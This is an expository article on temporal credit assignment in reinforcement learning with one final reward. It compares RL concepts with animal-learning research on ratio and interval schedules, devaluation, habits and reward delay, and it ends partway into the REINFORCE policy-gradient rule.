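# Sparse final rewards and temporal credit assignment in long reinforcement learning episodes

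## Episodes, final rewards and reward schedules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In many tasks the only informative reward comes at the end. A chess program may make forty moves before it learns whether it has won, and the result does not show which move decided the game. The learning rule must use this single reward to estimate how much each move contributed.

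Psychologists study a related problem in animals. They choose the rule that connects an action, such as pressing a lever, to food, and then look at what the animal has learned. Under some rules, animals press to get the food, while under others they tend to form habits and keep pressing even when the food is no longer worth having. To judge whether training on a single final reward resembles the habit-forming rules, we need the vocabulary of both fields.

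### Agents, episodes and returns

The program that acts is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formal definitions, which come down to these:

- A state, s, is the situation that the agent faces at one step; s_t is the state at step t.
- An action, a, is one of the choices open to the agent in that state.
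- A policy, π(a|s), is the agent's rule of behaviour: the probability that it takes action a in state s.
- An episode is one run of the task from its start to its end: s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, and so on up to step T, where r_t is the reward that follows action a_t.
- The return is the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay: G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r_T.
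- The value function is the expected return from a state under the current policy: v(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s].
- The action value is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards: q(s,a) = E[G_t | s_t = s, a_t = a].
- The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state: A(s,a) = q(s,a) − v(s).

The symbol E stands for an average over all the ways the episode might go. The agent has to estimate this average from experience. A critic is a learned estimate of the value function. A task has a final reward when every r_t except the last is zero.

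Suppose that a game gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with γ = 1, and that the agent has two moves in some position. It wins 80% of its games after the good move and 40% after the bad one, and it picks each half the time. The action values are then 0.8 and 0.4, the value of the position is 0.6, and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. If the policy improves until it picks the good move 90% of the time, the value of the position rises to 0.76 and the advantage of the good move falls to 0.04, although the action values still differ by 0.4. An advantage compares an action with what the agent usually does, so a small advantage can mean either that the choice hardly matters or that the agent already chooses well.

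### The credit assignment problem

The temporal credit assignment problem is working out how much each action in an episode contributed to the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky, who named the difficulty in his 1961 essay "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". Minsky asked whether, in a task with a million decisions, such as winning a game of chess, each decision could receive a millionth of the credit. He thought this works only where the parts that receive the credit are largely independent, and that a machine with such independent parts is a correspondingly weak problem-solver. He preferred to break the task into subgoals that can each succeed or fail.

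Temporal credit assignment is the problem of determining which moment in an episode deserves the credit. Determining which part of the learning system deserves it, such as which of a neural network's parameters, is called structural credit assignment. The word "temporal" appears in the title of Richard Sutton's 1984 thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. According to Barto, Sutton and Watkins, Sutton's 1984 work also further developed the adaptive critic, a component that an earlier program had used to balance a pole on a moving cart. That program received a signal only on failure, when the pole tipped too far or the cart hit the end of its track, and the critic learned from this late signal to evaluate the moments before it.

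More recently, in *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam and Griffiths formulated the problem as the question of how an agent's action in a particular state affects what happens later. This usually means the action's effect on the return, and the question applies separately to each state and action in the episode.

An action can be part of an optimal policy and still deserve no credit for the result, as an example from Pignatelli and colleagues shows. An agent chooses between two actions at every step, but its first action alone decides whether it will reach the reward of 1. Any policy that gets the first action right is optimal, whatever it does afterwards, so the later actions deserve no credit. Advantages reflect this. If the agent chooses its first action at random, the right choice has an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one −0.5, while every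 later action has an advantage of zero. The return from one successful episode, with γ = 1, is 1 at every step, so it does not distinguish the first action from the rest.

Credit assignment also differs from exploration, which means finding a reward in the first place. In the key-to-door task, a common test case, the agent must pick up a key that will later open a door with a reward behind it. The agent, or someone else, has to complete the whole sequence once before any learning rule can assign credit to picking up the key. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that experimenters often find it hard to tell whether an agent failed because it explored poorly or because it assigned credit poorly, and that it is an open question how large a share of successes a method needs before it starts to converge on good behaviour. Long episodes with one final reward tend to make both problems worse. The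 discussion below concerns an agent that already succeeds some of the time.

### Ratio and interval schedules

Psychologists can directly vary the link between action and outcome. In a free-operant experiment, an animal can respond as often as it likes, typically by pressing a lever, and a schedule determines which presses bring food. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, compare ratio and interval schedules to natural resources. On a ratio schedule, every response has the same chance of reward, however long ago the last reward came, as when an animal forages from a source that never runs out. On an interval schedule, some time must pass after a reward before another becomes available, and the next response then collects it. Nectar works similarly, because a flower takes time to refill after an animal drinks from it.

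Each schedule has a feedback function, a formula that gives the rate of reward, Y, for every rate of response, B. The ratio schedule has a straight line:

Y = nB

where n is the chance of reward per response. On a ratio of 20, n is 1/20, so an animal that presses 30 times a minute earns 1.5 rewards a minute, and one that presses 60 times earns 3. Twice the work brings twice the food.

For the interval schedule a widely accepted formula is

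Y = B/(tB + a)

where t is the average interval and a is a constant that depends on the conditions of the experiment. Take a random interval schedule, on which a reward has a fixed chance of becoming available in each second, and set t to one minute and a to 1. At 30 presses a minute the animal earns 30/31 of a reward per minute, or about 0.97. At 60 presses it earns 60/61, or about 0.98.

The reason is easier to see if we invert the formula. The average time between rewards is 1/Y = t + a/B, where t is the wait for a reward to become available and a/B is the wait for the next press to collect it. At 30 presses a minute, these waits are 60 seconds and 2 seconds. Doubling the press rate shortens the second wait to 1 second but doesn't change the first. Over this range, one extra reward requires 20 extra presses on the ratio schedule and roughly 1,900 on the interval schedule.

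| Presses per minute | Ratio of 20: rewards per minute | One-minute interval: rewards per minute | One-minute interval: average chance of reward per press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 30 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 3% |
| 60 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 2% |

The figure of 1,900 is uncertain. Perez and Dickinson note that researchers still argue about the exact form of the interval function, though they agree that it must flatten once the animal responds fast enough. How much an animal gains by pressing faster also depends on its current rate. An animal that presses very slowly gains a good deal by speeding up, and one that never presses gets no reward.

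Interval schedules also favour pauses. If a reward has a 1 in 60 chance of becoming available each second, a press made one second after the last has about a 2% chance of collecting one. After a 30-second pause, the chance is about 40%. On the ratio schedule it stays at 5% however long the animal waits. On both schedules, the reward can immediately follow the press that earns it. An interval schedule weakens the link between action and outcome only in that pressing faster earns little extra.

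### The outcome revaluation test

A rat may press a lever because it knows the lever brings pellets and wants them, or because pressing in that box has worked before. Its rate of pressing does not show which. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed when it depends on knowledge of what the action brings about and on the outcome's current value. They call it habitual when it continues after the outcome has lost its value or no longer depends on the action. To tell the two apart, they use the outcome revaluation test, which changes the outcome's value after training and checks whether the action changes with it.

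Perez and Dickinson illustrate the procedure with an early experiment by Adams and Dickinson (1981). Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever, let the rats eat one kind of pellet and made them ill afterwards, repeating this until the rats refused that kind. For some rats this was the pellet they had pressed the lever for, and for others it was the other kind. The experimenters then returned the lever and counted presses. Since all the rats had been made ill in the same way, a general loss of appetite or energy could not explain a difference between the groups. Adams and Dickinson found that rats pressed less if the lever's pellet was the one paired with illness, as expected if they knew which pellet the lever produced.

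During the final count the lever delivered nothing, which psychologists call testing in extinction. The inference depends on this, because if the lever had still produced the spoiled pellets, a rat with no idea of what pressing leads to could have pressed, gotten a spoiled pellet, and pressed less from then on. Without pellets, any difference between the groups has to come from knowledge the rats already had from training.

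Reinforcement learning researchers use "goal" differently from psychologists, to mean a preference over ways of behaving that a reward function can express. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Pignatelli and colleagues call the goal objective when the preference belongs to the designer and a separate agent does the learning. An agent can reach such a goal with or without knowing what its actions bring about, so a high return doesn't show whether it has that knowledge, just as a high rate of lever pressing doesn't show whether an animal does.

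### Effect, delay and noise

The link between an action and an outcome can be loose for quite different reasons, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

The action may have little effect on the outcome. Contingency is how much the probability or amount of an outcome changes with an action. It is low for an extra press at 30 presses a minute on the interval schedule, and zero for the later choices in the task where the opening decides everything. It can also be low because many routes lead to the same result and no single decision is essential, which Pignatelli and colleagues call dilution of credit. In all these cases the effect is small or absent, so more data will not reveal a large one.

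The outcome may instead come long after the action that led to it. Closeness in time between an action and its outcome is called contiguity, and it can be poor even when the outcome depends entirely on the action. For example, an agent cannot open a locked door without the key, however many steps earlier it had to pick the key up. Sometimes the agent must take further actions for the early one to have its effect, such as walking to the door. Sometimes everything it does in between is irrelevant, and a learning rule that gives more credit to recent actions will then reinforce whatever the agent happened to do last.

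Noise is a different problem, in which other causes of the outcome hide an action's real effect. Suppose that an action always adds 0.1 to the reward. If nothing else affects the reward, the agent can see the difference by trying the action once and omitting it once. If a coin toss also adds or subtracts 1, the agent needs around 800 trials with the action and 800 without before the difference in averages is twice its standard error. A learner can rely only on the experienced correlation, which is the correlation between action and outcome in its own behaviour so far, and over a few trials this may be very different from the contingency.

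Pignatelli and colleagues use somewhat different categories, separating delayed rewards from sparse ones, and rightly criticize the literature for often confusing the two. An action with delayed effects may influence outcomes very often, only later, whereas in a sparse task the agent's actions hardly change the outcome except in a few rare instances. But they group highly random environments with tasks whose goal is hard to reach, as cases where actions have little influence. Here it is better to separate randomness from lack of effect, because the two need entirely different remedies. An agent can average out noise over enough episodes, or subtract an estimate of what would have happened anyway, but neither step gives an action an effect it did not have.

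An interval schedule weakens the effect of responding faster but may not change contiguity, the closeness in time between response and reward. An episode with one final reward puts a delay between most of its actions and that reward, but may not make those actions matter less. The reward also depends on everything else that happened in the episode, which adds noise to estimates of any one action's effect. Which of these three problems (small effects, delay and noise) does a single final reward produce, and which can a learned value function remove?

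## What ratio, interval and delayed rewards do to goal-directed control

On a ratio schedule, a rat earns more by pressing a lever faster, but on an interval schedule, pressing faster soon earns almost nothing extra. Psychologists discovered partly through failed experiments that this difference affects what the rat learns. As Perez and Dickinson recount, three studies between 1974 and 1980 used interval schedules to look for goal-directed lever pressing in rats and did not find it. Adams and Dickinson found it in 1981 using a ratio schedule.

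### The yoking experiments

A rat on a ratio schedule usually presses faster than a rat on an interval schedule, so the two differ in how many rewards they earn and what share of their presses are rewarded. Either difference might explain why only the ratio-trained rat learns that pressing the lever produces the reward. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) ruled out both explanations by yoking, in which the rewards one animal earns determine the rewards available to another.

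They first matched the chance of reward per press by yoking each master rat on an interval schedule to a partner on a ratio schedule. If one in fifteen of the master's presses had earned a pellet, for instance, the partner's ratio was 15. They then devalued the pellets for half the rats in each group by pairing the food with illness. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats.

The next experiment matched rewards per minute by giving each interval-trained rat pellets at the rate its ratio-trained partner earned them. Again, only the ratio-trained rats were sensitive to devaluation. The interval-trained rats pressed more slowly, so each press was more likely to earn a pellet. If a high chance of reward per press produced goal-directed control, they should have shown more of it than the ratio-trained rats, but they showed none.

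Other laboratories have since found the same difference. The cleanest design puts one animal on both schedules, as *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* (Gremel and Costa, 2013) did with mice. Each mouse pressed a lever in the same position for the same food in two boxes with different walls. One box delivered food on a ratio schedule of 20 and the other on an interval schedule of 60 seconds. Before the test, the experimenters let the mice eat their fill of either the food they had worked for, which devalued it, or a different food. The control mice, whose brains were intact in this study of brain damage, pressed less after devaluation in the ratio box but not in the interval box. There were only six control mice, and the statistical interaction between schedule and devaluation was exactly at the conventional threshold (p = 0.05), so this experiment would be weak evidence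 on its own.

People's beliefs about how effective their actions are follow a similar pattern. Perez and Dickinson describe an experiment by Reed (2001) in which participants pressed a space bar in a fictional investment task and then judged how effective their presses had been. Participants gave higher ratings after ratio training than after interval training, whether the two were matched on the chance of reward per press or on the reward rate.

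### Dickinson's explanation: experienced correlation

After yoking, ratio and interval schedules still differ in how the rate of reward relates to the rate of pressing. In 1985 Dickinson proposed that animals learn what an action brings about from the correlation between these two rates in their own recent experience. On a ratio schedule, a rat gets many pellets in the minutes when it presses a lot and few when it presses little, while on an interval schedule it gets roughly the same number whether it presses a lot or a little.

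Perez and Dickinson turned this proposal into a model that a computer can run. The simulated animal divides its recent past into samples of 20 seconds and keeps 20 of them in memory, which makes 400 seconds in all. For each sample it holds two numbers, the presses b and the rewards r. It then computes an ordinary correlation coefficient across the samples:

ρ = cov(b, r) / (s_b · s_r)

Here cov(b, r) is the covariance, which is positive if samples with more presses than average also tend to have more rewards than average. The terms s_b and s_r are the standard deviations of presses and rewards. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. With each new sample, the animal drops the oldest one and recomputes the correlation.

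Suppose a rat makes 5, 10, 15 and 20 presses in four successive samples. A ratio schedule of 5 might deliver 1, 2, 2 and 4 pellets, which gives a correlation of 0.92 between presses and pellets. An interval schedule might deliver 1, 2, 2 and 1, for a correlation of zero.

The model calculates the strength of goal-directed control, g, from this correlation. The main simulations give equal weight to the latest value and the average of earlier ones. The simulated animal is also more likely to press when g is high, so pressing and knowledge of the outcome rise and fall together, as they did in Reed's participants.

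Dickinson used the same idea to explain why overtraining can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. A practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it doesn't find out what would happen at another rate. Adams reported the overtraining effect in 1982 for rats on several ratio schedules, even though each press on a ratio schedule has the same chance of reward throughout training.

Practice can greatly reduce the correlation between a rat's presses and its pellets, even though the contingency stays the same. Suppose a rat on a ratio of 20 averages 15 presses per sample, with a standard deviation of 5. The expected correlation is about 0.28, because luck accounts for most of the variation in pellets. If practice shrinks the standard deviation to 1 press, the correlation falls to about 0.06. With only 20 samples in memory, the rat could not tell this from zero, since chance alone commonly produces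 correlations of 0.2 in either direction.

### A second system for habits

Correlation cannot be the whole story, because rats on interval schedules do keep pressing. Perez and Dickinson therefore add a habit system that works by contiguity: a reward that closely follows a press strengthens the tendency to press in that place, and the rat stores nothing about what the reward was. If h is the strength of the habit, each press changes it as follows:

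- After a rewarded press, h rises by α₊ · [1 − (h + g)].
- After an unrewarded press, h falls by α₋ · (h + g).

The learning rates α₊ and α₋ are both between 0 and 1, and α₊ is larger so that the many unrewarded presses on a typical schedule don't wipe out the effect of the few rewarded ones. The term in brackets is a prediction error, the difference between the reward and what the two systems together had led the animal to expect.

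The chance of a press then depends on the sum I·g + h, where I is 1 if the animal still wants the outcome and 0 if not. Devaluation sets I to 0, so only h remains. In the simulations, g reached about 0.4 by the third session of ratio training and stayed near zero on a matched interval schedule, so early devaluation affected only the ratio-trained animals. With further training, h grew, pressing became steadier and g declined. The journal version, *A theory of actions and habits* (Pérez and Dickinson, 2020), still adds the outputs of the two systems.

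They chose addition because of a detail in the 1983 results. After devaluation, the ratio-trained rats still pressed about as much as the interval-trained rats. If matched rewards had built equal habits in both groups, this remaining pressing would be the habit, and the ratio-trained rats' extra pressing before devaluation would be the goal-directed part. But the equations don't produce quite equal habits. Because g enters the prediction error, a rat with a high g gains less habit from each reward and loses more from each unrewarded press. The model therefore implies a somewhat weaker habit after ratio training, and so less pressing than after interval training once the food is devalued. The original experiment could easily have missed such a small difference.

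The model fits some other results better. In an experiment by Balleine and Dickinson (1998), rats pressed a lever on a ratio of 20, so that each press had a 5% chance of producing food. The experimenters then added free food, with a 5% chance of delivery in each second without a press. For some rats, the free food was the same as the food from the lever, so they had nothing to gain by pressing. For others, it was different, so they could still control which food they got. The rats given different food pressed more. Both groups had the same opportunity to be distracted by free food, so the difference suggests that rats respond to contingency itself.

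The model also accounts for what happens when food stops altogether. A correlation is undefined if there are no rewards in memory, so g stays at its last value, and pressing dies out only because h becomes negative. Rescorla (1993) had found something close to this in rats. He stopped rewarding one of two responses, later restored it with a third food, and then devalued one of the original foods. The rats made the response that had once earned that food less often, and the reduction was about as large as in rats that had never gone through the unrewarded phase.

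The model predicts that ratio-trained and interval-trained animals will end up pressing at the same rate once habits take over, but real animals on ratio schedules keep pressing faster. Perez and Dickinson attribute this lasting difference to the way interval schedules reward pauses, which their habit system does not represent.

### Interval schedules with two levers

An interval schedule does not always produce a habit. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) trained one group of rats with two levers present at once, each on its own interval schedule. One lever delivered grain pellets and the other delivered sugar solution. A second group had a single lever for one of the foods and received the other food free at the same average rate. After 20 sessions, the experimenters devalued one food. This did not reduce pressing in the single-lever rats, but the rats trained with two levers pressed much less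 on the lever whose food had been devalued, even when only that lever was present during the test. Their sensitivity to devaluation therefore came from training with two levers and did not depend on having a choice during the test.

This result counts against the idea that interval schedules produce habits because they reward long pauses. They reward long pauses whether there is one lever or two, so if rewarding pauses made rats insensitive to devaluation, both groups should have been insensitive.

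The correlation account can still explain this result, because on an interval schedule the reward rate stops rising with the press rate only when the rat is already pressing fast. The rats in this experiment changed levers about every ten seconds, so their press rate on each lever kept dropping to zero. If a rat makes 15, 0, 15 and 0 presses on the grain lever and receives 1, 0, 1 and 0 grain pellets, presses and pellets are perfectly correlated, even though pressing 20 times instead of 15 would have earned no extra pellets.

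This answer holds only if the two levers give different foods. If both give grain, the rat receives grain whichever lever it is pressing, and the correlation for either lever falls to about zero. Holland (2004) had compared rats that earned one food with rats that earned two, training both groups on two responses under interval schedules. After long training, only the rats that earned two different foods were sensitive to devaluation.

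More recent experiments make the answer less convincing. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, trained rats with two retractable levers, presented one at a time with a minute between them. In each of three experiments, 24 male rats had 15 sessions on interval schedules that averaged either 15 or 90 seconds. The results below are from the unrewarded test. Effect sizes are generalized eta-squared (η²), for which about 0.02 counts as small, 0.13 as medium and 0.26 as large.

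| Experiment | Training | Total rewards | Effect of devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two foods, both levers on 15 seconds | 1,400 | None detected (p = 0.64) |
| 1 | Two foods, both levers on 90 seconds | 470 | Pressing fell (η² = 0.24) |
| 2 | Two foods, 15 seconds with 470 rewards or 90 seconds with 1,400 | As stated | Pressing fell overall (η² = 0.10), with no reliable difference between groups |
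| 3 | One food, one lever on 15 seconds and one on 90 | 235 and 700 | Pressing fell on both levers (η² = 0.54 and 0.56) |

Rats can evidently keep goal-directed control on interval schedules without ever choosing between levers. This is hard to explain with a 400-second memory. In the second experiment, each lever on the 90-second schedule stayed out for about 24 minutes at a time, so the memory would usually cover only one lever. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model needs a longer memory that can combine experience from separate periods. The third experiment also conflicts with Holland's result, since rats that earned the same food from both levers remained goal-directed. The two levers had different schedules, which may have helped the rats distinguish them.

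In the first experiment, devaluation had a clear effect at 90 seconds and no detectable effect at 15 seconds, but the difference between these effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Together, the first and second experiments suggest that many rewards at a high rate can produce a habit, which would be unexpected if long intervals were the cause.

### Testing correlation directly

In most of these experiments, the correlation changes along with something else. Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) tested Dickinson's idea directly in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*, and concluded that it fails for interval schedules. These schedules are the most important case for the idea, because it is supposed to explain why training on them so often leaves animals insensitive to devaluation.

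How often rewards come might matter instead. Hu and colleagues describe earlier work in which rats pressed a single lever on a random interval schedule of either 15 or 45 seconds. After moderate training, devaluation reduced pressing only on the 15-second schedule. After longer training, it did so on the 45-second schedule as well. The earlier researchers suggested that rats learn the link between pressing and food more slowly when rewards are rare, because a typical press is then further in time from any reward. On this view, a rat that looks habitual may not have learned the link well enough yet. This reverses the usual account of overtraining, in which rats learn the link first and become habitual with further practice.

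Rats also stayed goal-directed after long training on ratio schedules. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) compared rats on random ratios, where each press has the same chance of reward, with rats on fixed ratios, where a reward comes after a set number of presses. Early in training, the two groups differed in contiguity, which is how closely presses and rewards followed one another. But they were equally sensitive to devaluation, and this sensitivity appeared to grow over time. If Adams's 1982 result held generally, these rats should have become habitual. The results also don't support the idea that overall contiguity controls how fast goal-directed knowledge develops, at least over the range of contiguity that ratio schedules produce.

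Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018) studied a different question in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, but their results give some idea of how low the correlation between press rate and reward rate was by then. They trained 36 rats in three groups of 12. One group worked on a ratio of 20 throughout. Another worked on a regulated-probability interval schedule, which keeps the reward rate constant however fast the rat presses, as an interval schedule roughly does. It adjusts the chance of reward using the last 50 pauses, however, so a single long pause gains the rat almost nothing. The experienced correlations were similar on these schedules and approached zero as training went on. If ratio training in general drives the correlation to zero within 20 sessions, then lasting goal-directed control on ratio schedules must depend on something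 else, or on a memory of the correlation that fades very slowly. This argument combines results from two sets of rats that may have behaved differently, because the 2018 study did not include a devaluation test.

The 2018 study did measure how fast the rats pressed, and the results favoured the explanation based on pauses over the one based on correlation. Rats on the regulated schedule pressed about as fast as rats on the ratio schedule (a standardized difference of 0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.80). In the second half of the experiment, the third group moved to an ordinary interval schedule with the same reward rate and pressed more slowly than the regulated group (a difference of 0.57, from 0.09 to 1.05). The degrees of freedom imply that the analysis treated each rat's last three sessions as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show. The evidence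 from rats is mixed, because an earlier experiment in which rats pulled a chain had found faster responding on the ratio schedule than on the regulated one.

The evidence from people leans towards an explanation based on the correlation between response rate and reward rate. In *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate*, Pérez (2020) had the same participants work on ratio and interval schedules. They responded faster on the ratio schedule whether the schedules were matched on reward probability or on reward rate. Two kinds of interval schedule with the same correlation but different reward probabilities produced equal response rates. But people may press faster just because it earns more rewards, so pressing speed is a poor substitute for a devaluation test. Pérez and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rule about pauses, which can change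 pressing speed but, the Kosaki and Dickinson experiment suggests, does not determine whether rats are sensitive to devaluation.

Overtraining does not reliably produce habits. Perez and Dickinson cite several replications of the effect in rats, but also a study by Jonkman and colleagues (2010) in which rats stayed sensitive to devaluation through 20 sessions on an interval schedule. Many of the experiments reviewed in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* also found no habit after extensive training. In one human experiment in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, on responses that avoid an unpleasant outcome, eight and even sixteen times as much practice had no measurable effect on flexibility.

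Researchers usually infer a habit when they find no difference in responding for valued and devalued outcomes. With only six or a dozen animals per group, they will often miss a real but modest difference, so some reported habits are probably goal-directed actions. Findings that goal-directed control lasts don't have this weakness, because they rest on detected differences.

### Delayed rewards

On an ordinary ratio or interval schedule, food arrives as soon as a press earns it. Dickinson and colleagues (1992) made every press produce food, but only after 16, 32 or 64 seconds. The rats pressed less the longer the delay, so delay alone reduced pressing, without any weakening of the contingency between pressing and food.

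Perez and Dickinson use correlation to explain this too. If food arrives 16 seconds after a press and the memory samples last 20 seconds, only presses in the first 4 seconds of a sample share that sample with their food. With delays of 32 and 64 seconds, none do. The correlation falls as more presses land in a different sample from the food they earned.

This explanation depends heavily on the length of the samples. Perez and Dickinson report that lengths between 10 and 120 seconds made little difference to their simulations of ordinary ratio and interval schedules. With delayed rewards, sample length should matter a great deal, as the arithmetic in the table shows for presses spread evenly across each sample.

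| Delay between press and reward | Share of rewards in the same 20-second sample as the press | Share in the same 120-second sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 75% | 96% |
| 16 seconds | 20% | 87% |
| 20 seconds | 0% | 83% |
| 32 seconds | 0% | 73% |
| 64 seconds | 0% | 47% |

A 20-second delay would remove little of the correlation for an animal with 120-second samples, but could remove nearly all of it for one with 20-second samples. The model can therefore fit strong or weak effects of a given delay unless something else fixes the sample length. A direct rule that credit fades with time would account for the effect of delay more simply.

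Slower pressing alone does not show that the rats had formed a habit, so Urcelay and Jonkman (2019), in *Delayed rewards facilitate habit formation*, combined delay with devaluation in two experiments. According to Perez and Dickinson, rats trained without a delay were sensitive to devaluation, and a 20-second delay abolished this sensitivity. In one of the experiments, the same rats pressed one lever in one setting for an immediate pellet and another lever in a second setting for a delayed pellet of a different flavour, with the flavours counterbalanced. The experimenters then let the rats fill up on one kind of pellet and tested both levers without delivering any pellets. Devaluation reduced pressing more in the setting with immediate rewards.

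In the within-animal comparison, the same rat adjusted one action more than the other, depending on when the food had come, so delay does not simply make a rat inflexible in general. The literature is still small, and when Perez and Urcelay reviewed it in *Delayed rewards weaken human goal directed actions* (2025), they found no other evidence on delay and devaluation in any species.

Three further experiments tested people, with 53, 39 and 198 participants. Each participant played a stockbroker who worked in Paris and London and could press keys to buy shares in two fictitious companies in each city. The result of a purchase appeared at once in one city and after 5 seconds in the other. After four blocks of training, participants learned that one company's shares had crashed and the other's had improved. They then continued investing without feedback.

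During training, the delay reliably slowed responding in all three experiments. Its effect on revaluation is less certain. If delay weakens goal-directed control, the gap in responding between the improved company and the crashed company should be smaller for the city with delayed feedback. The gap was smaller in each experiment, but the planned test was not significant in any of them (p = 0.062, 0.151 and 0.098). The interaction was significant but small when all 290 participants were pooled (p = 0.018, η² = 0.02). In the pooled data, participants responded more for the improved company than for the crashed one when feedback had been immediate (p = 0.004), but showed no detectable difference when it had been delayed (p = 0.866).

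Perez and Urcelay preregistered the analysis for the third experiment, but they pooled the data only after seeing that all three results pointed in the same direction, which makes the pooled result less secure than a planned one. The third experiment was also by far the largest, and it found no overall effect of revaluation (p = 0.724), which makes it difficult to measure how much a delay weakens that effect. A different statistical model, which allows for differences between individuals, did find the interaction in the first and third experiments, but the researchers chose that model after inspecting the data. The result is best read as weak support for the rat findings, which used a delay four times as long.

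In the last two experiments, participants also reported which key had bought shares in which company, scoring from 0 to 2 for each city. They averaged 1.24 with immediate feedback and 0.96 with feedback delayed by 5 seconds, a difference of 0.29 before rounding (95% interval 0.10 to 0.47), so the delay made them worse at reporting what their actions had done. Yet participants with better scores were not detectably more sensitive to revaluation. Perez and Urcelay infer that a weaker experienced correlation lowers both the score and the sensitivity. The data fit a direct effect of contiguity equally well, because every delay in the experiment changed both the correlation and the contiguity.

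### Correlation, contiguity, choice and timing

Uncertainty about when a reward will come may also weaken goal-directed control. Perez and Dickinson cite DeRusso and colleagues (2010), who compared random intervals with fixed intervals, on which a reward always becomes available after the same time. After equally long training, only the animals on the random schedule were insensitive to devaluation. Either correlation or timing could explain this difference. Animals on a fixed interval press slowly just after a reward and faster as the next one approaches, so their press rate keeps varying and remains correlated with the reward rate. They can also learn when the food is due, which is impossible on a random interval.

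But unpredictable timing cannot explain why ratio and interval schedules differ in their effects. A rat that presses steadily on a random ratio gets its pellets at times that are just as hard to predict as on a random interval, yet ratio-trained rats are more likely to stay goal-directed. Some experiments link habits to too much predictability instead. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that the appearance of a lever, a conspicuous signal that food is available, makes rats insensitive to devaluation. Hu and colleagues suggest that such signals let an animal pay less attention to what it is doing. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* also supports a role for attention, since it reports that rats do not express habits when they keep attending to time. If attention is the common factor,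 timing matters only through how much attention it requires, and the same uncertainty could protect against habit in one task and have no effect in another.

The evidence that choice keeps behavior goal-directed is stronger, although the benefit seems to come from learning about two actions that an animal can tell apart by their results, rather than from choosing between them. Hu and colleagues' rats never had two levers available at once, yet most groups remained goal-directed. The only group that showed no effect of devaluation had received 1,400 rewards at a high rate. Psychologists linked interval schedules to habits by studying a single lever on such a schedule, which is an unusually poor setting for learning what an action does.

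Animals clearly respond to how much an outcome depends on their actions, as the free-food experiment shows. Dickinson's further claim, that they track this through the moment-to-moment correlation between response and reward rates, is in doubt. The direct test on interval schedules went against it, and rats on ratio schedules keep their goal-directed control through training that probably leaves little correlation to track. But his proposal is the only one of these that explains the 1983 experiments, two-lever training and delay with one formula, which is a reason to try repairing it with a longer memory before discarding it.

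Weak contiguity between action and reward is the most plausible explanation for a loss of goal-directed control when delays are long. In rats, a 20-second delay was enough to remove sensitivity to devaluation, and no interval schedule is needed to explain the loss. This result is more relevant than the interval results to rewards at the end of an episode, because most actions in a long episode precede the reward by many steps. The small differences in contiguity between ratio schedules seem to matter much less.

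To separate a direct effect of delay from an effect of correlation, an experiment would have to vary the two independently. It could put rats on a ratio schedule with a 20-second delay and make their rate of pressing change slowly, for example by alternately presenting the lever for ten minutes and withdrawing it for ten. Pressing and food would then rise and fall together almost perfectly over an hour, even though each pellet still arrived late. The rats should stay sensitive to devaluation if they track correlation over long periods, but not if they need the food to follow soon after the press.

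## What one final reward tells each action: returns and discounting

In rats, a 20-second delay between a lever press and its food was enough to remove goal-directed control. A learning program need not depend on the action and reward being close in time. The simplest rule for learning from a final reward keeps a running sum of what the agent did and, when the reward arrives, applies that reward equally to every action in the episode.

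### The policy-gradient update

Suppose that the policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and that each episode τ ends with a return R(τ). The average return is

J(θ) = Σ P(τ)·R(τ)

where P(τ) is the probability of the episode under the current policy and the sum runs over every possible episode. The agent should move θ along the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest. It can't compute the sum, because there are far too many possible episodes. But since ∇P = P·∇log P, the gradient is itself an average over the episodes that the policy produces:

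∇J = Σ P(τ)·∇log P(τ)·R(τ) = E[R·∇log P(τ)]

The probability of an episode is a product of the probability of its first state, the probability of each action under the policy, and the probability of each next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the action terms in that sum depend on θ. The others drop out of the gradient, so the agent doesn't need to know how its environment works. After each episode it changes its parameters by

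Δθ = α·R·Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t)

where α is the learning rate and ∇log π(a_t|s_t) is the direction that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named rules of this form REINFORCE and worked out the case of a single reward at the end of an episode. He noted that the agent needs only one running total per parameter. It adds up the ∇log π terms during the episode, without decaying earlier terms as an eligibility trace would, and multiplies the total by the final reward.

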